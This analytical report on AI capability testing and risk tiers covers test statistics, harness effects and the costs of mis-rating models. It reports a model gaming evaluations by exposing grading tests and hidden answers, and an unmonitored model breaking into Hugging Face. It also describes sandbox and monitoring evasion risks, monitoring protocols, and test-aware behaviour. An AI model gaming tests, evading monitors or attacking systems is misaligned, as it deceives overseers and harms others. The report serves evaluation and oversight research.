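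A test therefore gives a lower bound on capability, as Collman and colleagues argued. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. In an early test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw. Project Naptime then gave the same model a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. A developer that had used the first result to conclude that the model was below a capability threshold would have been badly wrong.

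Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests cannot set an upper bound on what a model can do. For misuse, though, they think it is enough for testers to be better than attackers at finding the model's abilities. Testers can have advantages, such as a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests and the chance to train it further. If skilled testers with those advantages can't find an ability, an amateur probably won't either. Their failure is weaker evidence about what a well-funded state could find, and weaker still about what a misaligned model could do by itself, since it might use abilities that no human tester has found.

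Testers lose most of their advantage over outsiders once a model's weights are public. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) points out that outsiders with a better scaffold, more computing power or different hunches can get more out of a model than its developer did. It recommends that developers publish their results as lower bounds and disclose how they tested, so that others know what the developers didn't try.

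### What ten failures prove

Even a well-designed test can miss an ability by chance. Suppose a model attacks a practice network ten times and fails every time. If its true chance of success on each attempt is *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of ten failures is (1 − *p*)^10. To find the highest success rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

(1 − *p*)^10 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

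A model that fails a task ten times out of ten could still have a success rate of about one in four, which is the upper limit at 95% confidence. When every attempt fails, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so it takes 30 straight failures to bring it down to about 10%, and 300 to bring it down to 1%.

Low success rates matter because attackers can try again. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten tests in a row, but someone who runs it 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success. In cybersecurity, another attempt may take only some computing time, though a defender might notice it. In biology, each attempt can take months of laboratory work, so a low success rate is more reassuring there.

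The 26% figure accounts only for bad luck. If a fault in the scaffold makes every attempt fail, ten or even 300 attempts are no more informative than one.

Success rates from a few attempts are also hard to compare. AISI built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps to capture completely, or about 20 hours of work for a person. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. About a month later, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it reported that a later version of the same model had finished in 6 of 10.

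Ten attempts per version are too few to show that the success rate doubled. The 95% ranges overlap heavily, at roughly 7% to 65% for the earlier version and 26% to 88% for the later one. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would still appear more than a third of the time.

Another result is better evidence of a change. The earlier version could not finish AISI's second network, Cooling Tower, but the newer one finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, becoming the first model to do so. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, but the three successes show that the newer version can finish the network. They also show that AISI was right to be cautious about drawing conclusions from the earlier failure. Cooling Tower tests attacks on industrial equipment, and the earlier version had got stuck on the ordinary computer systems it had to get through first.

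Testers can learn more from each attempt by counting the steps the model completes. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Testers who score partial progress can see that a model is approaching a threshold before it first completes the whole task.

The two versions of Mythos Preview also confused the public debate. Some people argued that the model was hardly better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI explains that several benchmark results came from the early version, which was close to GPT-5.5, whereas Anthropic's partners received the later, much stronger one. A test result applies only to the version tested, so a developer that tests an early version and releases a later one may give the later one too low a tier.

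### Tests that models have outgrown

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, shows what happens when a test becomes too easy. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled people first attempt a set of software tasks so that it can estimate how long each one takes. The model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the length of the task, which in simplified form is

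P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the time a person needs and *b* sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks. The horizon *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A horizon of two hours doesn't mean that the model works unaided for two hours, since it usually finishes much faster than a person would.

To find *h*, METR needs some tasks that the model fails. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), Lee notes that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so there was little evidence of where its ability ended. METR estimated 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein stressed that the result was "extremely noisy".

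For Mythos Preview, METR could say only "at least 16 hours", with a range from 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder reports that just five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, and METR now warns that measurements above that length are unreliable.

AISI has the same difficulty in cybersecurity. The longest task in its main set takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI lifted its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI knows the limit understates what models can do, but keeps it because success rates would otherwise be too high to calculate a time horizon. The limit is sensible for comparing models over time, but a developer trying to rule out that a model has reached a threshold needs to test without it.

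New tests help for a while. METR warns in the rest of the title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, if the longest tasks in a new test were four times as long as those the best model can complete, models would be able to complete them in a little over seven months. Designing such tasks and paying people to spend weeks on them for comparison could easily take that long.

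### Scoring, test software and computing budgets

A model's score also depends on how testers count cheating. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same basic scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests used to mark it. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR (2026) reported that the time horizon it measured depended almost entirely on how it treated these attempts.

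| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

Each rule for scoring cheating has a defect. A model that cheats may also be able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives credit for a trick that may work only because of a bug in the test, although finding such bugs is a useful skill for a hacker. When METR left the attempts out, it had no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. The top of the resulting range, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

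METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It still concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. That conclusion is reasonable, but it didn't come from METR's main test, and OpenAI supplied the other benchmark scores.

The software around a model can matter even more than the scoring rule. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple, unfamiliar games whose rules and goal the player must work out without instructions. In July 2026 OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on it. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official test software, or harness, deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long, so the model had to work out each game afresh at every turn.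 OpenAI switched on two features that it uses in its own products, one to keep the reasoning and one, called compaction, to summarise long histories.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later found a similar effect. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives Astra's best scores as 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that has both features. Those results used different reasoning settings. With both harnesses at the maximum setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%.

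The table compares this with older examples. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites the Claude 3.5 Sonnet example, which comes from a benchmark of software repairs.

| Model and test | Weaker set-up | Stronger set-up | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflows | 5% | 71% | Scaffold |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, software repairs | 33% | 62.2% | Low or high elicitation |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC-AGI-3 public games | 13.3% | 38.3% | Retained reasoning and compaction |
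| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 semi-private games, maximum reasoning | 62.7% | 98.6% | Retained reasoning and compaction |

ARC Prize plans to publish both kinds of score because they measure different things. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal tools, so it allows a fairer comparison between models. The other harness shows how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. That score matters more for a risk tier, because someone misusing the product has those features too.

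Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. On the same harness as Sol, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. With the better harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test anything dangerous, but a cyber or biology test that deletes a model's reasoning could understate the model's ability just as badly.

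Astra's results suggest that developers shouldn't assume better scaffolds have stopped being a source of error in tests. AISI found that the best ones added almost 40% to success rates on a software benchmark in late 2024. This gain had since shrunk, though AISI couldn't tell why.

Testers also decide how much computing power a model may use for each attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares a tight budget to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. It tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with far larger budgets than usual. On the five main benchmarks, each attempt could use 5 to 30 million tokens, between ten and a thousand times the typical amount. The models could also summarise their earlier work and submit new answers repeatedly.

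Larger test budgets raised scores substantially in cybersecurity and mathematics, and less on some other benchmarks. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. A developer that keeps the same budget for consistency may therefore underestimate each generation of models by more than the last.

Some of these gains depended on help that a real attacker might not get. In half of the main runs, the model received automatic feedback on whether each answer was correct. A hacker gets similar feedback when an exploit works or fails, but someone growing a virus may wait days or weeks to learn whether it worked. The mathematics test also had only 12 problems. The general finding is still convincing because it held across several kinds of task, and the researchers deliberately used simple methods rather than the best available for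 each model.

McFadyen and colleagues want testers to publish a curve of performance against computing budget instead of a single score. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the model could do more with a larger budget. AISI saw this in The Last Ones, where Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. A flat curve is better evidence of a limit, though a time limit or poor handling of long histories can also flatten it. The low end of the curve also shows what an attacker with little money could achieve.

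*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's ability, made without details of the elicitation, is really a claim about a "testing configuration". If a developer reports that a model failed a test but doesn't say which version it tested, or with what tools and budget, outsiders have almost no way to judge whether the model's risk tier is right.

### Scores that are too high

Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. If the questions and answers are on the internet, a model may have seen them during training and can repeat an answer it could not have worked out. ARC Prize guards against this by reporting top scores only on tasks it hasn't published (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). METR runs its private tasks only through services that promise not to keep the data. But outsiders can't check private tasks for mistakes.

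Mistakes in the tasks can make a score too high or too low. A bug may let a model pass without doing the work, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol, or reject a correct answer. If 10 of 100 tasks reject every correct answer, a perfect model scores 90%, and testers may wrongly think it still has limits. Each faulty task has a larger effect when there are few tasks. With five tasks of 16 hours or more, one faulty task is a fifth of the evidence at that length. METR has several people review suspicious runs and repairs broken tasks during an evaluation, which is one reason the process takes at least a week or two. Mistakes can also occur when the results are analyzed. In March 2026, METR corrected one in the statistical model it used to estimate its published horizons.

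A harder problem is that tests are often easier than the activity they represent. AISI's simulated networks are small and have no active defenders. The model starts with access to the network and isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore says it can't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity includes automating attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, so finishing The Last Ones would not by itself show that a model had met that part of the threshold. The same test can understate a model's capability by limiting its tokens and overstate it by leaving out defenders, and nobody knows whether the two errors are similar in size.

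METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can mark. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic checks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that few tasks penalize mistakes, that none involve other people or AI agents, and that the human times come from a small, unrepresentative group. He concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers or cause a catastrophe. That conclusion goes too far, since METR acknowledged most of these problems itself, and a test with an unreliable scale can still show that one model is better than another. But his criticism is a good reason not to treat a 16-hour horizon as two days of an employee's work.

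Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the published forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that the tasks models complete reliably at these companies are far shorter than the benchmarks imply. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolating METR's chart would predict. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published similar detail.

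METR's November update supports the same conclusion for work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

High scores in cybersecurity probably carry over to real attacks better than high scores in research carry over to real research. A computer can check whether an exploit works, and developers can train models intensively on anything a computer can check. It is harder to grade a model's choice of which experiment to run next, and harder to train the model to choose well. Critics of benchmarks therefore have a stronger case against ratings for automated research than against ratings for hacking.

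Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which can make a result misleading in either direction.

### Signals that a tier may be wrong

A developer can't repeat every test every week, so it needs signs that a model needs testing again. A large improvement over the previous model is one of the easiest signs to spot. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how companies compare a new model with one they have already assessed, and test further if the new one is clearly stronger. METR used similar reasoning when it called OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk increment. It had checked that the model was on the existing trend and that OpenAI had not changed the model's design, training or tools in ways that mattered for risk.

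A jump in measured capability means that conclusions about the old model may no longer apply to the new one. It doesn't show that the new model has crossed any particular threshold, and sometimes the cause is only a better harness. The lack of a jump doesn't rule out a large change. METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, but with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, so a doubling could go undetected. Several small steps can also add up to a large one, as OpenAI recognised with ChatGPT agent. And a model may gain a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, without improving on older benchmarks.

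Disagreement between testers is another reason to recheck an assessment. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached its automated research threshold, which includes doubling the pace of AI progress, and it invited METR to check. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by Rodriguez, reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the question and estimated that by October, Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. In a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR said the threshold had apparently already been crossed.

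This doesn't prove that Anthropic was wrong in August. METR's estimate was for two months later, and its range includes values well below two. If AI caused 80% of a doubling, AI alone accounts for a factor of about 1.8, slightly below the threshold on a strict reading. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But the tier is uncertain when one careful estimate is this close to the threshold and another puts the company below it.

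Many disagreements may arise simply because testers used different versions of the model, different software or different budgets, as with Mythos Preview and Astra. This is worth checking before arguing about the tier. Testers can also agree and still be wrong if they all used the same faulty test.

When someone releases a better tool, such as an improved scaffold, the developer can easily check whether it helps by rerunning the tasks that the model failed. If the model now succeeds, its measured capability has risen and the old tier may be too low. If it still fails, the developer has learned only that this tool doesn't help. A new tool is no reason to repeat tests in which the model already showed an ability.

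Experts sometimes notice changes that don't show up in test scores. Anthropic's outside testers thought Claude Opus 4 was qualitatively different from earlier models, even though its score on one set of weapons questions hadn't improved. Experts can also judge whether a new ability removes an obstacle that used to stop attackers. But they are a poor guide to how often a novice would succeed. Experts surveyed before Hong's laboratory trial expected far more participants to finish than actually did. Published studies also have limits, since they typically test models well behind the best available at the time, according to an audit of 4,766 papers by Gringras and Salahshoor cited in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*.

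People use a released model far more than any tester can, so its behaviour in use may reveal abilities that testing missed. OpenAI became suspicious of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 because the same model had solved a long-standing mathematics problem and completed a Pokémon game. Staff then read records of its attempts and found that the test was at fault. Use can also show that tests overrated a model, if it did well in them but keeps failing at similar work in practice. Ordinary use is weak evidence about the most dangerous abilities, because safeguards block many of the relevant requests and successful attackers have good reason to keep quiet.

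An incident is the strongest evidence that a model can do something under real conditions. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that OpenAI's model could attack an outside company. But one incident doesn't show how often the model would succeed or how it would do against a stronger target. An incident may also result more from missing safeguards than from a new ability, so investigators need to find out what tools and access the model had before they can tell whether the tier was wrong.

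## What it costs to rate a model too low or too high

Tests can understate or overstate a model's capability, so a developer sometimes has to choose which mistake to risk. A model in too low a tier lacks protections it needs, while one in too high a tier burdens people with protections that prevent nothing. Much of the disagreement between supporters of the precautionary and evidence-first rules is about which mistake does more harm, and by how much.

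### When the tier is too low

If OpenAI wrongly rates a model below High, it can release the model under its Preparedness Framework without showing that the safeguards against misuse meet the High standard. A High rating in any area also triggers a separate report on safeguards against a misaligned model, so underestimating a model's hacking ability can reduce scrutiny of how it behaves on its own. Smaller models derived from the under-rated model can be rated too low as a result.

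An under-rated model lacks safeguards meant to prevent what the framework calls severe harm, on the scale of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For the worst biological threats, OpenAI writes of millions of deaths. Under-rating a model raises the chance of such a disaster but doesn't cause one by itself, since someone still has to attempt the harm and succeed, or the model has to cause it unprompted.

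Weak controls on internal use are a particular problem in cybersecurity. OpenAI warns in the framework that a model that can get past its sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) or its monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track and reduce every other risk. A developer that under-rates such a model may rely on controls the model can defeat, or leave some of them off. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company didn't know about the attack until a week later. OpenAI said tests it ran afterwards indicated that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in.

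After OpenAI's models found and used a zero-day flaw, the technology newsletter Platformer asked the company whether one of the models involved had already reached the Critical threshold. If so, OpenAI should have halted development under its own rules. The company didn't answer. One such flaw doesn't meet the definition, which refers to many critical systems, but a rating that nobody has made yet can determine whether a company must stop development.

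When a model is rated too low, outsiders lose information as well as protection. OpenAI promises to publish details of a model's safeguards if the model is beyond the High threshold, but makes no such promise for a model rated below it. A company deciding whether to let an AI agent into its network could take "below High" as a sign that it needs few precautions of its own.

Correcting a low rating late also costs money and delays research. After the break-in, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed the work project by project to decide what could safely resume. OpenAI writes that meeting its new security standards "has incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of that expense was unavoidable, because more capable models would have needed stronger controls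 anyway. But OpenAI could have built more of those controls in advance, without stopping work already under way.

### When the tier is too high

The best-documented case of safeguards blocking legitimate work also came from the Hugging Face break-in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack. The company wanted AI agents to use it to reconstruct what had happened, identify the stolen credentials, and separate real damage from decoys. Staff first tried leading commercial models, but the analysis meant submitting real attack commands and exploit code. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker.

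Hugging Face moved the work to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that is open-weight, meaning anybody can download it. The analysis took hours, when it would usually take days. Running the model on its own computers also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials within the company. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", according to Hugging Face's later report.

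Hugging Face said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models, and advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack. The damage in this case seems modest, since Hugging Face had the skill and hardware to switch models, both of which a small company under attack might have lacked.

Safeguards inconvenience legitimate users even when the tier is right and the protection is real. When the tier is too high, users face the same inconvenience for no benefit. The documented cases therefore help to show how much over-rating would inconvenience users, but they don't prove that Anthropic had over-rated any of its models.

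Claude Fable 5 gives some idea of how much of this inconvenience is avoidable. When the model's safeguards detect a risky topic, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. At the launch in June 2026, Anthropic said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model safely and quickly. They would sometimes catch harmless requests, it said, but on average they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) announced a change that cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's own tests. Users would now have less trouble with everyday questions, such as what a lab result or a symptom meant. If the change didn't weaken protection against weapons, about 85% of the earlier switches in those tests were unnecessary.

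Fable 5 also had safeguards that limited its help with developing frontier language models, and at first users couldn't see them. After complaints, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make them visible. A hidden restriction is worse for users than an open refusal, because someone who gets a poor answer can't tell whether to rephrase the question or use another model.

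Safeguards can also hinder people who might discover that a tier is wrong. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the difficulty outside testers had with Fable 5. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, found that the weaker model took over on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index, so the published score was a blend of two models. Another tester, Vals AI, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions it was given. Independent measurements in those subjects would be the most useful for checking the tier.

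A government can cause similar harm. On 12 June, the United States placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the country. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Access returned on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the administration feared hostile users could get past the safeguards. During the suspension, the administration let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5.

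The export controls rested on the same kind of judgement about danger as a risk tier. Their effects went far beyond what the government's order required, because Anthropic had no way to apply the controls only to the people they covered. In a statement reproduced by the blogger Willison (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the suspension prevented anything.

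OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would interrupt some legitimate work. They might flag tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, or long-running agents. In ChatGPT and the coding product Codex, the user may then have to review an action before the model continues. For customers who build their own software on the model, the task stops. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that the company also acknowledged the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from finding and fixing flaws in their systems. In cybersecurity, rating a model too high can therefore increase danger, because flaws that defenders fail to fix stay open to attackers.

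Monitoring also takes computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new system adds roughly 20% to the computation used to run the monitored models, although this varies widely between tasks. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computation. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

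If the model is harmless, those people are spending time that a more dangerous one may need. Safety research can also slow down. In August, a significant number of Astra projects were still on hold because OpenAI had not yet moved them to more secure systems. The company was moving safety and alignment work first, which suggests that some of it had been on hold too.

Over-rating a model may also make people take later warnings less seriously, as false alarms can. There is little evidence yet that this has happened with AI risk tiers. A precautionary tier is especially likely to have this effect, because people may mistake it for proof of danger.

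### Comparing the two costs

A simple rule from decision theory combines these losses with the strength of the evidence. In this rule, *p* is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. *F* is the loss from over-rating it, including blocked users, delays and wasted computation. *M* is the loss from under-rating it, which is the harm the missing safeguards would be expected to prevent, minus the losses those safeguards would cause.

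If the developer raises the tier, it makes a mistake only if the model has not crossed, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. If it keeps the lower tier, it makes a mistake only if the model has crossed, and the expected cost is *pM*. Raising the tier is cheaper on average when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If rating a model too low is as bad as rating it too high, the developer should raise the tier only when the model has more likely than not crossed the threshold. If rating it too low is nine times as bad, a probability above 10% is enough, and if it is 19 times as bad, a probability above 5% is enough.

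The rule does not inherently favour caution. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) derives the same formula for deciding whether a donated kidney should stay in the standard order of allocation. In its main results, a miss is weighted half as heavily as a false alarm, so the kidney stays in the standard order only if the probability is at least two-thirds.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Out of 1,000 models like the one in question, suppose 200 have crossed the threshold, so the probability before testing is 20%. A test catches 70% of the models that have crossed and wrongly flags 10% of the others. It therefore catches 140 of the 200 and misses 60. Of the other 800 it flags 80 and clears 720. The developer's model gets a negative result, which puts it in a group of 780, and 60 of those have crossed:

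*p* = 60 / (60 + 720) ≈ 7.7%.

If *M* is 19 times *F*, the bar is 5% and the developer should choose the higher tier despite the negative result. If *M* is nine times *F*, the bar is 10% and the lower tier is better. The better choice switches from the lower tier to the higher one when *M* is 12 times *F*. Two people who agree about every test result can therefore choose different tiers if they disagree about the ratio of *M* to *F*.

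The next table varies the invented numbers but keeps the 10% rate of wrong flags.

| Probability before the test | Share of crossings the test catches | Probability after a negative result | Raise the tier if *M* is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% | 1.7% | 57 × *F* |
| 20% | 70% | 7.7% | 12 × *F* |
| 20% | 90% | 2.7% | 36 × *F* |
| 50% | 70% | 25% | 3 × *F* |

Better elicitation makes a negative result more reassuring, as the third row shows. Adding a second test that caught 70% of crossings would help as much as the improvement to 90%, but only if its errors were independent of the first test's.

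With *M* at 19 times *F*, the original test can't change the decision. A positive result raises *p* to about 64% and a negative one lowers it to 7.7%, and both are above the 5% bar. A developer following the rule would put all 1,000 models in the higher tier, including the 800 that don't belong there. This is the situation behind the complaint that precautionary tiers never come down. The decision may still be right, since rating 800 models too high can do less harm than rating 60 too low. But repeating the original test for show would waste time, and the developer needs a better one before it can justify lowering any tier.

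### Problems with the rule

The losses *F* and *M* fall on different people, although the formula assigns both to a single decision-maker. The developer pays for monitoring and loses sales during a delay. Its customers put up with refusals, and the victims of an attack may never have used the model. Hugging Face suffered both kinds of loss within days, first from an OpenAI model that its developer had under-rated and then from the safeguards on Anthropic's models.

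A developer that counts only its own losses will set too high a threshold for the higher tier. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that under-rating harms society 100 times as much as over-rating, but the developer would bear only a tenth of that harm and all the losses from over-rating. For the developer, *M* is then only ten times *F*, so with *p* at 7.7% it keeps the lower tier, although the higher one would be better for society. This is a good argument for legal liability, and for letting someone other than the developer estimate the losses. Outsiders won't all agree either. In discussing when a company should have to undergo an audit, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that some groups may tolerate unnecessary audits more readily than missed dangers, and others the reverse.

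*M* is extremely hard to estimate because nobody can reliably tell one chance in 1,000 from one in 500 for an event that has never happened. That difference can change which tier is better. Suppose a disaster would cost $200 billion, at the low end of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and the missing safeguards add one chance in 1,000 that it happens. *M* is then $200 million. If over-rating would cost $20 million, *M* is ten times *F*, and with *p* at 7.7% the lower tier is narrowly justified. If the added chance is one in 500, *M* is 20 times *F* and the higher tier is clearly better.

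*M* is also smaller if an attacker could get the same help from a downloadable model. In the Hugging Face case, an open-weight model read the record of an attack when the commercial models refused to. A model that can do this may still be unable to carry out an attack, so the case doesn't show that a downloadable model would help an attacker as much.

Some people would reject using averages when the possible harm is this large. They could reasonably give extra weight to irreversible outcomes, which would favour the higher tier, but that weight needs a limit. If *M* is 1,000 times *F*, the threshold for the higher tier falls to about 0.1%, and hardly any test could justify the lower tier for a capable model. The rule is most useful for showing which assumptions a decision depends on. A developer that keeps the lower tier at *p* = 7.7% is implying that under-rating would be less than 12 times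 as bad as over-rating, and others can then ask whether it believes that.

The inconvenience of a high tier also changes over time. Anthropic's August update shows that a developer can sometimes remove most of it within two months while keeping the safeguards in place. *F* is much lower if clumsy safeguards soon become more precise than if they stay clumsy for years. This favours caution at first, provided the developer later fixes the safeguards.

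The most practical objection is that developers seldom have only two options. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can order a deep dive before it decides. A developer can also release most of a model while restricting its riskiest abilities, as OpenAI planned to do with Astra by giving its advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first. OpenAI also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk, so most customers face fewer restrictions.

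Suppose such partial safeguards cost 30% as much as the full set when the model is harmless and prevent 80% of the harm when it isn't. With *p* at 7.7%, the expected costs in these invented cases are as follows.

| Choice | If *M* is 9 × *F* | If *M* is 19 × *F* |
|---|---|---|
| Lower tier | 0.69 × *F* | 1.46 × *F* |
| Partial safeguards | 0.42 × *F* | 0.57 × *F* |
| Higher tier | 0.92 × *F* | 0.92 × *F* |

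Partial safeguards have the lowest expected cost in both columns, so people who disagree about *M* could still agree on what to do. This depends on the safeguards working well. If they prevented only 20% of the harm, their expected cost in the last column would be 1.45 × *F*, and the full set would be better. Restricting access, for example, prevents little harm if thieves can copy the model.

Partial measures also need preparation. A company under attack can't wait several days for a provider to confirm that it is a legitimate defender, so the provider has to vet such users beforehand. Similarly, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for its American customers too because it had no system for checking nationality on the day the order arrived.

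## Whether developers correct their own ratings

Under most current rules, the company that chose a model's tier also decides whether to change it. This works only if the company acts when the evidence no longer supports the tier, even if that is expensive. Critics say that OpenAI and Anthropic have sometimes avoided the consequences of a high tier by reinterpreting or rewriting a rule. Both companies reject most of these accusations, and both have also raised tiers voluntarily.

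### The missing safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and, as a precaution, treated it as High for cybersecurity. Within a week, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards that the tier required. The group said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without safeguards against misalignment (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). If so, OpenAI would have broken its own framework and SB 53, the California law that requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

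OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, because the model didn't need those safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) notes that the company had "recently realized" its framework was ambiguous. The company had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

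The words "in conjunction with" appear in the Preparedness Framework's description of a risk, not in the requirement itself. OpenAI sets out its tiers in a table with separate columns for the threshold, the risk and the safeguards. In the risk column, OpenAI explains that a model with High cyber capability "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" could get past the company's sandboxes and monitoring. In the safeguards column, it requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, without mentioning autonomy. A second table covers abilities that OpenAI is still studying. Under long-range autonomy, OpenAI calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High or Critical in any area.

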